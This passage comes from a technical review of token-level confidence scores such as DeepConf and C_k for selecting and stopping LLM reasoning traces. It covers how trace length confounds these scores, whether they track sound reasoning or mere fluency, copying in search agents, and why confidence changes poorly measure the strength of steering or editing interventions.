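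The learned detector in the table combines the strength of the fluctuations in eight frequency bands. After the length correction, it was still clearly better than chance on GSM8K but close to chance on MATH500, where it trained on only about 25 problems at a time. A simpler detector that uses only the fastest band and needs no training had an AUROC of 0.554 on MATH500 and 0.549 on GSM8K after the same correction, though the interval for GSM8K just includes 0.5. Combining this simpler score with length did no better than length alone on either benchmark. The agreement between benchmarks suggests that the signal is real, but it is too weak to help choose an answer.

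### Votes and early stopping

Filtering traces by confidence made little difference to the accuracy of the final answers, and no score helped consistently. On MATH500, voting among only the top-scoring 6% to 75% of traces gave between 89.0% and 92.0% accuracy, depending on the score and the fraction kept, compared with 92.0% for voting among all traces. On GSM8K, the filtered votes gave between 87.7% and 93.3%, compared with 91.0% for all traces.

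The MATH500 result is almost uninformative, because even a perfect selector would have solved only one more problem than the vote. At least one of the 16 traces was right on 92.5% of the problems. GSM8K is a better test. At least one trace was right on 98.0% of its problems, so a perfect selector would have solved 21 more than the vote.

Mallappa also simulated early stopping on the finished traces. Four complete warm-up traces set a confidence baseline for each problem, and a detector could stop any of the other 12 traces when confidence fell too far below that baseline. The detectors included DeepConf's moving average and CUSUM, a classical method that adds up shortfalls until the total crosses a limit. Early stopping should be compared with generating fewer traces and ignoring confidence.

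On MATH500, with half the full number of tokens, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy and the best detector gave 88.4%. With 70% of the tokens, sampling fewer traces gave 90.8%, CUSUM 89.4% and DeepConf's window 88.7%. On GSM8K, all of these methods were within 0.6 points of each other when using between 40% and 70% of the tokens. Gaps of one or two points amount to only a few problems, so they don't show that confidence-based stopping is harmful. But it didn't beat sampling fewer traces here, which it would need to do to be worth using.

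Cutting every trace at the same length did far worse on both benchmarks, because it discarded long traces that would have added votes for the right answer. Short length helps identify correct answers among traces for the same problem, but a single cap puts every problem that needs long reasoning at a disadvantage.

### Does the result apply to larger models?

Mallappa tested only one small model, at one temperature and one value of k, and does not claim that confidence filtering fails for larger models. The math problems in the audit were much easier than the contest problems on which Fu and colleagues reported their gains. Only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong answers to compare.

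The objection about trace length is partly an argument against DeepConf. Many of Mallappa's traces were shorter than a single window, but in the tests by Fu and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B averaged about 21,000 tokens per trace on AIME25. A trace of that length holds ten separate windows, so the minimum is more likely to be low by chance. If confidence drifts as slowly in large models as in small ones, their lowest group confidence should depend on length at least as much.

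The case for tail confidence is stronger, because it averages a fixed number of tokens at the end of the trace and so doesn't fall automatically as the trace grows, and because Fu and colleagues got their best average gain with it. In the audit, length again did as well or better. However, a 2,048-token tail covers the whole of most GSM8K traces, so the audit hardly tested the end of the trace separately from the rest.

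Chen and colleagues compared length and confidence in eight configurations of models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. For each question set and each measure, they sorted the responses into five groups by that measure and correlated it with accuracy across the groups. The average correlation was 0.594 for shortness and 0.605 for self-certainty. Each correlation rests on only five points, the groups mix easy and hard questions, and the study used self-certainty instead of C_20. Even so, it shows that shortness can still predict accuracy about as well as a confidence score in much larger models.

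Wang and colleagues came closer to controlling for length. They divided the 512 traces for each question into the 256 shortest and the 256 longest, and applied their method to each half separately. With the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the method beat majority voting by 4.2 points (five of 120 questions) in each half. With Gemma, the margin was 3.3 points for the short traces and 5.0 for the long ones. If the method only separated short traces from long ones, it should have lost much of its advantage within each half.

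This is the best evidence that C_20 carries information beyond length in larger models, but it is indirect. Lengths still vary a lot within each half, and the researchers didn't compare their method with choosing the shortest traces within the halves. Their score also depends on the rise in confidence rather than the minimum that DeepConf uses. A more direct test would use DeepConf's large sets of traces to compare a vote among the most confident 10% with a vote among the shortest 10%.

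### A network that reads the whole confidence curve

A poor summary of a trace's C_20 values, such as the minimum, could discard useful information. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* describes a small neural network, NeuralConf, trained to predict from the full sequence whether the trace's answer is right. The network receives up to the last 2,048 values and none of the text.

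The experiment used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Mallappa, with 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions per benchmark. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH and the science and mathematics subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The network trained on 600 questions, and the final test used another 300. The table gives the accuracy of the final vote in percent.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
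|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.33 | 94.67 | 81.67 |
| Top 90% by tail confidence | 93.67 | 94.67 | 82.00 |
| Top 10% by tail confidence | 92.33 | 93.67 | 74.67 |
| Top 10% by bottom-10% confidence | 92.00 | 92.67 | 73.33 |
| Vote weighted by NeuralConf | 94.07 | 94.93 | 82.40 |

NeuralConf beats the majority vote by about two questions out of 300 on GSM8K, one on MATH and two on MMLU. The paper reports small standard deviations over five training runs, but these measure only the effect of retraining the network, not how much the result would change with a different set of questions. The strict filters lost 21 and 25 questions on MMLU, which seems too many to explain only by having fewer voters.

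NeuralConf separated right traces from wrong ones much more clearly than these votes suggest, and its AUROC was higher than that of tail confidence at every input length tested. But this AUROC pools traces from different questions. Each question's traces were either all in the training set or all in the test set, which prevents the network from memorising questions, but it can still learn what confidence looks like on an easy question. This would raise the pooled AUROC without helping to choose between answers to the same question. The paper explains the small gains differently, arguing that a vote is too coarse a measure to reflect changes in trace quality. Both explanations may be right, and an AUROC computed within each question would help to separate them.

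The paper controls for length only in part. Its illustration of how well the network separates right traces from wrong ones uses only the last 2,048 tokens of traces at least that long, so the network couldn't measure length directly. In the voting experiment, zeros pad the front of shorter traces. A mask excludes this padding from the final average, but the network may still detect where it ends. The paper has no baseline that uses only length, so its results are compatible with Mallappa's.

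Its positional results are more informative. Confidence in a 64-token window generally predicted correctness better when the window was near the end of the trace, which supports using tail confidence rather than the mean. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, confidence predicted correctness only modestly better than chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but much better with a 7-billion-parameter one. This gives some support to the objection that Mallappa's model was too small. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also found, using other measures, that how uncertainty changes over a trace predicts correctness, although the curves for right and wrong traces overlap.

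### What other replications found

In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) tested DeepConf on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an even smaller model that writes short solutions. They reduced the window to 64 tokens and used at most eight traces per question. On GSM8K with eight traces, the best version of DeepConf was 33.4% accurate, and majority voting at a temperature of 1 was 31.6% accurate. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised majority voting to 41.3%.

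The 1.8-point gain is probably not meaningful, because the researchers tried 30 combinations of score and voting rule and reported the best for each number of traces. Random variation alone can also produce a difference that large. A filter that keeps the top 10% of eight traces keeps one trace, so weighting the vote can't change its answer, yet the weighted and unweighted versions differed by as much as 2.1 points. The filters were clearly less accurate than a full vote, at 19.7% to 26.6%, which is unsurprising when they leave only one or two traces.

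Replications with larger models and more traces are more favourable to confidence filtering. With 512 traces per question, Wang and colleagues compared majority voting with DeepConf's top-10% tail filter for four models on four mathematics contests. The filter raised average accuracy from 69.2% to 72.9%, or 18 more questions out of 480. Accuracy rose in nine of the 16 combinations of model and contest and fell in one. With 5 to 15 traces, the same filter stayed within one percentage point of majority voting in five of six tests. These results suggest that the gains in the original DeepConf tests were not due to chance, but they don't show whether filtering by length would have worked as well.

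Weighted votes have done less well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven ways of weighting a vote on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight traces per question. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, five did, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. The study did not test C_20 or filtering, so it doesn't contradict the gains from tail filtering. It agrees with the finding by Fu and colleagues that weighting alone barely changes a vote. Outside mathematics, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* reports that DeepConf completed 18.3% to 24.7% of the tasks in a second website benchmark, compared with 27.4% for a method that asks a model to choose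 between the proposed actions.

### Ranking traces is different from ranking problems

Length and confidence both seem to predict correctness much better when a test compares answers to different problems. Althoubi found that length alone had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500 for the eight models. Mallappa's within-problem figure for part of the same benchmark was 0.715. The two studies used different models, but difficulty probably accounts for much of the gap, since hard problems produce both longer traces and more mistakes. The AUROC for length was much lower on multiple-choice questions, between 0.521 and 0.798.

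Other signals can depend on trace length even when their definitions don't include it. When Althoubi counted hedging expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in the output of Qwen3-8B, the count had an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500. This fell to 0.474 after correction for length, because longer traces contain more of these words.

A signal that ranks problems could still identify questions that need more traces, a stronger model or a human check, but it may not improve a vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that token log-probabilities carried some information about correctness but did not help to choose between answers to the same question. In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each GPQA Diamond question 64 times. Even when an answer disagreed with the most common one, the model usually produced it with near certainty. The median log-probability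 margin was at least 20.4, which is a probability ratio of about 700 million.

Calibrating confidence is even harder. Althoubi combined six confidence signals to estimate the probability that an answer is correct, fitting the combination on one model family and applying it to another. It could still mostly rank correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC between 0.806 and 0.864 in five of six transfers, but its probabilities were less reliable. On Olmo models, the average calibration error was 0.343 when the combination was fitted on Gemma models, compared with 0.097 when it was fitted on Olmo itself.

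Lowest group confidence also has a calibration problem, because its value depends on how much text the model has written. A longer trace is therefore more likely to fall below a fixed stopping threshold, even if its reasoning is no worse. DeepConf's warm-up traces adjust the threshold for the difficulty of each problem, but not for differences in length between traces for the same problem.

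## Does token confidence respond to sound reasoning or to predictable text?

Token confidence seems to respond mainly to how predictable the text is from one token to the next, and much less to whether each step follows from the earlier ones. When researchers hid or scrambled the earlier steps of a trace, selecting answers by related confidence scores still yielded almost as many correct ones. Repetitive text can raise confidence without improving the reasoning, and text copied from documents is also easier to predict. However, some of this evidence is weaker than its headline claims suggest, and in a few models the most confident traces contain better reasoning.

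### Scoring each step without the steps before it

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether confidence scores depend on the links between reasoning steps. They tested three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct) on two mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500 and GSM8K) and three multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, LogiQA (logic questions) and AR-LSAT (puzzles from the American law school admission test). Each model wrote ten traces per question. They then used self-certainty, entropy and the average log-probability of the generated tokens separately to select one trace per question. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the selected trace was right.

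Kim and Kim rescored the same traces after damaging the links between steps, treating each stretch of text between punctuation marks as a step. In one test they blocked attention, which lets a model use earlier text, so that the scorer could use the question and the current step but no previous steps. In a harsher version, they blocked the question too. In another test, they used a scorer with only 0.5 billion parameters because it can recognise a normal sentence but can't follow long arguments. They also shuffled the steps, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each step separately, and cut off the ends of traces.

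Suppose a trace derives "2x = 14" and then states "so x = 8". A scorer with access to both steps can give "8" a low probability, but with only the second step, it has no basis for ranking 7 above 8. If a confidence score finds right answers by detecting such errors, blocking attention between steps should reduce its accuracy towards that of a random choice. If its accuracy doesn't fall, the score must depend on something within the individual steps. Kim and Kim conclude that this is mostly local fluency, meaning how natural each step sounds by itself.

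### How much accuracy the damage cost

The table shows average accuracy over the five benchmarks, in percent, from the paper's main results.

| Model | Undamaged | Earlier steps hidden | Question hidden too | 0.5B scorer | Steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51.8 | 50.0 | 49.4 | 46.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama | 32.0 | 29.7 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 30.1 |
| Phi | 32.3 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 30.7 | 34.6 |
| Average | 38.7 | 37.3 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 38.3 |

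Kim and Kim put the average loss in accuracy at less than one percentage point, but in these figures only shuffling has such a small effect. The averages in the paper's text also differ from those in its tables. The text says that hiding earlier steps raised Qwen's accuracy by 0.75 points and lowered Phi's by 6.9, while the tables show losses of 1.8 for Qwen and 0.2 for Phi. Qwen's loss with the small scorer is 0.7 points in the text and 5.1 in the table. The tables' averages match their entries, so the text may describe an earlier set of runs.

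The main tables have other problems. Qwen scores 36.4% on GSM8K in these tables but about 96% in an appendix, which is far more plausible for grade-school problems. On AR-LSAT, the main figure is 22.6%, while the appendix figure is 80% or more. AR-LSAT questions have five options, so 22.6% is hardly better than guessing, and damaging the traces can't lower it much. Kim and Kim also describe the main results as averages over the three confidence scores. But every entry corresponds to a whole number of questions, which would rarely happen with an average of three, so the tables probably show only one score.

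The appendix gives separate results for all three scores, but only for the small scorer and for shuffled steps. Averaged over models, benchmarks and scores, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 56.0% with the small scorer and to 56.4% with shuffled steps. These more believable figures support the paper's general claim that the damage lowers accuracy only slightly.

The main tables contain exceptions. When Kim and Kim hid the earlier steps, Qwen's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 52.0% to 45.5%, a loss of 13 questions out of 198. Llama's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 46.2% to 39.4%, and then to 36.4% without the question. It is hard to know how far to trust these falls, because the appendix has no matching results for hidden steps. It does have matching results for the small scorer. Switching to that scorer cut Qwen's accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 52.0% to 32.8% in the main table. In the appendix,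 the switch lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.6% for self-certainty and made no difference for log-probability.

The paraphrasing and truncation tests covered only Qwen on MATH-500. Paraphrasing changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, or one problem. Keeping only the first part of each trace, less than half the average trace length, worked about as well as keeping all of it. But the chosen trace was already right on about 95% of the problems, so the choice between traces could matter on only a few.

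### Local information is not always fluency

A loss of one or two points should be compared with the accuracy the score adds over a random choice, even though it is small relative to total accuracy. Kim and Kim give a random baseline for only one case, Phi on GPQA Diamond. There, a random trace was right 23.9% of the time and the trace chosen by the undamaged score was right 21.7% of the time, so even the undamaged score was no better than a random choice.

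Kang and colleagues found that using self-certainty to select responses raised Llama's accuracy by 7.6 points on MATH and 6.8 on GSM8K. In Kim and Kim's appendix, shuffling the reasoning steps lowered the same model's accuracy under self-certainty selection by 6.0 points on MATH-500 and 3.9 on GSM8K. The two studies used different temperatures and numbers of responses, but the comparison suggests that shuffling can remove a large part of the gain from self-certainty. For Qwen, shuffling lowered average accuracy under self-certainty selection by only 0.3 points.

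A score that works on isolated steps isn't necessarily measuring fluency. A scorer can detect the error in "7 × 8 = 54" without any earlier text. Shuffled traces also keep all their expressions of doubt, such as "I'm confused", which may be more common in wrong traces. The experiments are therefore better evidence that most of the usable signal is local than that it is fluency.

Kim and Kim did not test C_k. Of the three scores they tested, self-certainty is the most similar to it. They averaged every score over the full trace, so their results don't cover confidence in DeepConf's lowest window or in the tail of a trace.

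### Subtracting the local part

If ordinary confidence mixes local fluency with the links between steps, subtracting the local part might leave a better measure of reasoning. Kim and Kim propose a contrastive score based on this idea:

contrastive score = R − 0.5 × R_alone

Here R is the trace's ordinary confidence, and R_alone is its confidence when each step is scored without the question or the other steps. Suppose one trace has an R of 16 and an R_alone of 15, and another has 15.5 and 12. The first has higher ordinary confidence, but the second has the higher contrastive score (9.5 against 8.5) because context raises its confidence more.

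The paper's text contradicts its table. According to the text, the contrastive score was more accurate than self-certainty (39.11% compared with 38.72%) and more sensitive to damaged reasoning. In the table, self-certainty was more accurate on all five benchmarks, averaging 58.6% compared with 57.9%. It was also more sensitive. Shuffling lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 1.0 for the contrastive score, and the small scorer lowered them by 2.3 and 1.8. The idea behind the contrastive score is reasonable, but these results give no reason to use it.

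### Text copied from search results

Copying is an extreme case of predictable text. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) uses C_k to study it in search agents, which are models that look up documents, read them and then answer a question. The agent's context includes every document it retrieves, so when it copies a name or a date, it assigns high probability to the next token. The probability is high because the text is easy to copy, whether or not the document is relevant.

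They tested five models on four sets of research questions, with eight attempts per question, and weighted each attempt's vote by its lowest group confidence, a measure from DeepConf. They don't give a value for k in their formula for C_k, but the scores in their examples, between 6.4 and 8, suggest it is well below 20. They counted a token as copied if its characters appeared anywhere in the documents retrieved during that attempt. In a sample of attempts by one model, Tongyi-DeepResearch, copied tokens had an average log-probability 0.50 higher than other tokens, which makes a copied token about 1.65 times as probable.

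By this definition, the median attempt copied 93% of its tokens. But the definition is loose, because long documents contain nearly every common word. The model would have written many of the "copied" tokens anyway, and the uncopied tokens are unusual ones that are harder to predict in any context. Excluding common words left the gap at 0.54, but this addresses only the first problem.

In a better test, the model scored the same answers twice, once with the documents in its context and once with a placeholder in place of each document. Without the documents, copied tokens lost 0.22 in log-probability and other tokens lost 0.11. Copied tokens lost more in 82 of 100 attempts. The documents therefore make copied tokens easier to predict, but the extra loss is much smaller than the original gap of 0.50. The two measurements used different parts of the output, so they aren't strictly comparable,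 but much of the original gap probably comes from the kind of words that get copied.

Kook and colleagues argue that copying gives every attempt at a question nearly the same DeepConf confidence score. A weighted vote depends on differences in these scores. For Tongyi-DeepResearch, differences between attempts at the same question accounted for 39% of the variance in scores on the questions with the least copying and 20% on those with the most.

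They then recalculated the scores without the copied tokens. The scores spread out again within questions, whose share of the variance rose in eight of ten combinations of model and question set. But the AUROC for separating right attempts from wrong ones fell in nine of the ten, and its average dropped from 0.71 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Voting accuracy rose in two combinations, stayed the same in three and fell in five.

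Kook and colleagues conclude that copied tokens flatten the scores but also carry most of their information about correctness. Noise could produce the same pattern, because excluding 80% to 90% of the tokens leaves far fewer to average, which would spread the scores out by chance and make them less accurate. The experiment didn't test this explanation by excluding the same number of tokens at random. Comparing the ten combinations doesn't support the flattening claim either. The combination with the least copying (78%) had one of the lowest shares of variance within questions (13%), while the highest share (52%) came from a combination with 92% copying.

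DeepConf's weights also barely affect votes on mathematics problems, where there are no documents to copy, so copying can't be the only reason the scores are so similar. On the search questions, DeepConf still beat majority voting in 12 of 20 combinations and lost in two, with an average gain of 0.9 points.

The study makes a stronger case for using evidence from outside the model. Its alternative to DeepConf weights each vote by the share of words in the final answer that also appear in the best-matching document. This method did at least as well as DeepConf in all 20 combinations and scored 2.3 points higher on average. It can still favour a wrong answer that uses the wording of a relevant document, which explained 24 of the 26 errors the researchers examined.

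### Dips at "Wait" and a peak at the answer

Within a trace, confidence falls at words that signal reconsideration, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Mallappa averaged C_20 around these words. At the word itself, confidence fell to about 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's mean on MATH500 and 1.0 below it on GSM8K, then recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces, so it doesn't indicate whether the model has found a real mistake.

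Incorrect traces contained more of these words. On MATH500 they had 6.7 per thousand tokens, compared with 5.8 in correct traces, though the interval for the difference reaches zero. On GSM8K the figures were 7.7 and 6.9. Differences of this size hardly affect an average over a long window. If the dip in confidence at each word fades steadily over 50 tokens, 0.9 extra dips per thousand tokens lower average confidence by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

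Larger models show a bigger difference between correct and incorrect traces. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of particular words at the start of each paragraph of a trace. In DeepSeek's R1-32B, the probability of "Wait" averaged 15.4% in correct traces and 25.8% in incorrect ones. "Therefore" showed the reverse pattern, averaging 4.1% in correct traces and 1.6% in incorrect ones. These averages combine easy and hard questions, so some of the difference probably reflects question difficulty.

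The same word can also have different functions at different points in a trace. Hwang and colleagues cut traces off at successive points and asked the model for its answer each time. When the model reached the right answer, that answer's probability usually jumped instead of rising gradually. "Wait" tended to extend or revise the reasoning before the jump, and to introduce a check on an answer the model had already reached after it. A drop in C_20 at "wait" wouldn't distinguish between these uses.

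Many different words can open a sentence, so C_20 probably falls at most sentence openings, and part of the dip at "Wait" may not reflect doubt. Comparing "Wait" with ordinary openings such as "So" or "Now" would show how much of the dip is specific to reconsidering.

Confidence also peaks where the model first reaches its final answer. *TERMINATOR* aligns 3,200 traces from mathematics, science and programming problems at this point and averages their C_20. Average confidence rose before the answer, dropped sharply after it and then partly recovered. The peak and the drop appeared in all four datasets. The alignment uses the model's final answer whether or not it was right, so the peak is not evidence of correctness.

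The paper attributes the drop to self-doubt because the model often writes "wait" or "but" straight after an answer. Predictability could also explain much of the pattern. By the end of a calculation, the preceding text almost determines the result, so few next tokens are plausible. After the result, the text can continue in many ways. Lining up the traces at intermediate results would show whether the pattern is specific to the final answer.

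The average also leaves out many of the less orderly traces. A second model had to find where each trace first reached its answer, and it succeeded on only 75% of Qwen3-8B's traces. The traces it failed on had a median length of 5,691 tokens, compared with 3,037 for the others. Even in the remaining traces, the peak is hard to see without averaging, so *TERMINATOR* decides when to stop a trace using a classifier trained on the model's hidden states instead of a peak in C_20.

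### Are the most confident traces better reasoned?

The most direct test is to grade the reasoning in confident traces. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 traces per problem from nine open models on six benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini graded a selection of the traces for internal consistency, logical flow, useful steps and factual accuracy. Its grades, on a scale from 1 to 5, were within one point of a human grader's in 78% of cases.

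Their measure of confidence is the average probability of the least probable 10% of the tokens the model wrote. The ranking of the nine models hardly changed when the researchers used the average log-probability of the whole trace instead, but they did not try C_k.

The table gives the average reasoning grade, rescaled to 0–100, for each model's most confident half and most confident tenth of traces. The last column comes from a separate test on 50 questions per benchmark, which compared each question's most confident trace with another of its traces, chosen at random.

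| Model | Most confident 50% | Most confident 10% | Gain from choosing the most confident trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 72.2 | 79.9 | +7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 85.7 | 88.5 | +5.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 76.3 | +3.5 |
| Phi-4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.7 | 63.1 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 76.9 | 73.8 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.5 | 68.1 | −9.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 40.1 | 26.3 | −12.3 |
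| Phi-4-Reasoning | 81.5 | 69.7 | −13.4 |

The two DeepSeek models provide the best evidence that confidence can track sound reasoning. Their reasoning grades rose as the filter became stricter, and their most confident trace for a question was better than a random one. But choosing the most confident trace improved the reasoning for four of the nine models and worsened it for five, with an average loss of 2.6 points. The grader also saw the correct answer, so the grades may partly reflect correct answers rather than sound reasoning.

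Pathak and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning may explain which models benefit, though they call the evidence suggestive. The two DeepSeek models fit this explanation only loosely, because they learned by imitating a larger model's traces. The experiment wasn't designed to separate the effects of training method, model size and training data.

In several of its most confident traces, Phi-4-Reasoning solved the problem in a few correct lines and then repeated phrases such as "I'll produce final answer" for thousands of characters. The repetition raised their confidence to between the 93rd and 96th percentiles, but the grader mostly gave them 1 or 2 out of 5 for consistency, flow and usefulness. C_20 might not have this weakness, since repetitive responses scored low on self-certainty in tests by Kang and colleagues.

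## Can a change in confidence show how strongly an intervention changed behaviour?

A change in confidence does not by itself show how strongly an intervention changed behaviour, so behaviour has to be measured directly. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations, weights, prompt or reasoning text. It can reverse what the model is about to write without changing C_k, and it can change C_k a great deal while the text stays the same. Averages over whole traces are also hard to compare, because a model usually writes different text after an intervention, and different text has different confidence.

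### What the arithmetic allows

C_k depends on the probabilities but not on which token has which. In the earlier prediction A, the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05. Suppose they are "plus" and "minus", and an intervention swaps their probabilities. The model now writes "minus" nine times in ten, but C_5 is still 3.16. The total variation distance between the predictions before and after the swap, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy, self-certainty and the top-two margin don't change either.

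Confidence can also change a lot when the next-token distribution barely changes. Suppose that the tokens ranked 2 to 20 each have a probability of 0.0001, the top token has the rest, and an intervention lowers each of the nineteen to 0.0000001. Each of their logarithms falls by 6.9, so C_20 rises by 19/20 of that, from 8.75 to 15.31. The total variation distance between the two distributions is only about 0.002.

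An intervention can also scale all the logits together. Write z for a logit and Z for the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. Since log P(i) = z(i) − log Z, the definition of C_k becomes

C_k = log Z − (average of the top k logits)

If every logit is multiplied by a positive number a, the order of the tokens can't change, but C_k does. At a = 1 its rate of change is

dC_k/da = Σ P(i) z(i) − (average of the top k logits)

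The sum is the average logit weighted by probability. The most probable tokens have the highest logits, so this weighted average is usually larger than the plain average, and sharpening a prediction usually raises C_k. The exception is a prediction with a lot of probability outside the top k. In the kettle example, doubling every logit raises C_3 by 0.87, but a model that always writes its top choice would still write "stove".

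By the same formula, the gradient of C_k with respect to token i's logit is P(i) − 1/k if the token is in the top k, which gives the 1/k threshold described earlier, and P(i) if it is not. A small push to a token at that threshold has almost no effect on the score, even if the researcher is trying to promote that token. A large push can make the score misleading. Suppose that the top token has a probability of 0.90 and an intervention raises a rival from 0.01 to 0.50 by increasing only the rival's logit. The original top token falls to 0.45. The rival is now the top token and the prediction is much less certain, but C_20 rises by 0.45 because the other eighteen tokens in the top 20 have become less probable.

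The table compares the four invented changes. The KL divergence is measured from the original distribution to the new one.

| Change | Change in C_k | Total variation | KL divergence | New top token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 0.90 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.85 | 2.46 | yes |
| Lower ranks 2 to 20 | +6.56 | 0.002 | 0.01 | no |
| Double the logits (kettle) | +0.87 | 0.23 | 0.29 | no |
| Raise a rival from 0.01 to 0.50 | +0.45 | 0.49 | 0.64 | yes |

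The same problem appears in published data as well as in invented numbers. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's internal activations, to make Llama 2 7B Chat prefer immediate rewards. The paper lists the model's ten most probable next tokens at one position, with and without steering. Based on those probabilities, steering raises C_10 only from about 3.5 to 3.9, although the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.6. The top token was "option" without steering, but "latter" and "immediate" tied at 0.39 with steering, and these two tokens lead to opposite choices.

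### Neurons that change the spread but not the ranking

Real models contain components that scale the logits in roughly this way. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which are units in a model's last layer with large output weights. These neurons have almost no direct effect on the logits because they write to directions in the model's internal state that the final conversion into logits nearly ignores. They affect the logits indirectly through LayerNorm, a step that divides the state by its standard deviation before the conversion. When a neuron adds a large amount in an ignored direction, it increases the divisor, which shrinks the rest of the state and therefore the logits.

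To test this explanation, the researchers fixed neurons at their average activation, first with the LayerNorm divisor free to change and then with it held constant. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, holding the divisor constant removed much of the effect on the model's prediction error. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding it constant made no significant difference. The researchers also found similar neurons in larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

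When GPT-2 Small read the same 100 tokens twice, it became very confident during the repetition, and one entropy neuron partly counteracted this. Holding that neuron at its average value from the first reading cut entropy by up to 70%. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, since it slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large errors on confidently wrong ones. A steering vector that changed the activity of such a neuron could therefore change C_k a lot while hardly changing the ranking of the tokens.

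Later work supports the mechanism but leaves its importance in modern models unclear. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, retrained GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm. Removing the contribution of the three main entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium then had no effect, as the explanation predicts. The retrained model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose to 0.034, probably from 0.019. (The paper gives the original error as 0.0019, but its interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the overconfidence is too large for the neurons alone to explain.

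*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in base models and in the versions trained further to follow instructions. The paper concludes that these neurons can't explain why the models differ in confidence. The finding doesn't support that conclusion, because a neuron can become more or less active even if its output weights stay the same. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up the work on repeated text by examining whether entropy neurons help control copying from the context.

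Steering can also change the spread in other ways. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identified directions in a model's activations that represent how surprising the latest input token was. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. Similarly, if a researcher inserts a sentence that the model would not have written, confidence may fall because the sentence is unexpected, regardless of its meaning.

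### Why averages before and after don't match

Suppose a model's C_20 averages 20 on the symbols in its equations and 10 on the words that open its sentences. If 80% of its tokens are symbols and the rest are opening words, the overall average is 18. Now suppose an intervention makes the model explain itself more, so that only 60% are symbols. The overall average falls to 16, although the model's average confidence on each kind of token is unchanged. Trace length causes a similar problem for DeepConf's lowest group confidence, which tends to fall as a trace grows.

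Teacher forcing removes this problem. The researcher feeds both versions of the model the same text, instead of letting each write its own, and records their predictions at every position. The choice of text still matters, because text from either version is slightly unusual for the other, so it's best to score both models on text from each. The table gives invented averages of C_20 for a steered model.

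| | Text written by the original model | Text written by the steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by the original model | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| Scored by the steered model | 17.2 | 15.5 |

When each model is measured on its own text, confidence falls by 1.5 with steering, from 17.0 to 15.5. But on identical text, steering raises confidence by 0.1 or 0.2. The whole fall occurs because the steered model writes text that is harder for both versions to predict. Steering therefore causes the fall by changing what the model writes, and the fall should not be reported as a loss of certainty.

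However, teacher forcing can't replace free generation, because it hides how changes build up. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested methods for editing facts stored in a model's weights. Earlier tests fed the model the correct answer token by token, so an error in one token couldn't affect the next, and cut the output at the length of the right answer. Success rates in those tests were about 96%. When Yang and colleagues edited Llama 2 7B Chat to correct questions it had got wrong and let it answer freely, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average. Two of the methods often led the model to give the right answer and then continue with false information. Teacher forcing was one of several differences between the tests, but Yang and colleagues identify it and the length cut as the differences that inflated the earlier results most.

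Steering can have the same problem. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) chose steering vectors to produce training targets on text a model had already written. When it applied the same vectors throughout free generation, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 67.6% to 25.6% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 40.4% to 13.8% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points for three other models.

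### A paired design

To relate C_k to the strength of an intervention, a study needs to measure both on the same problems. A sound study would have five parts.

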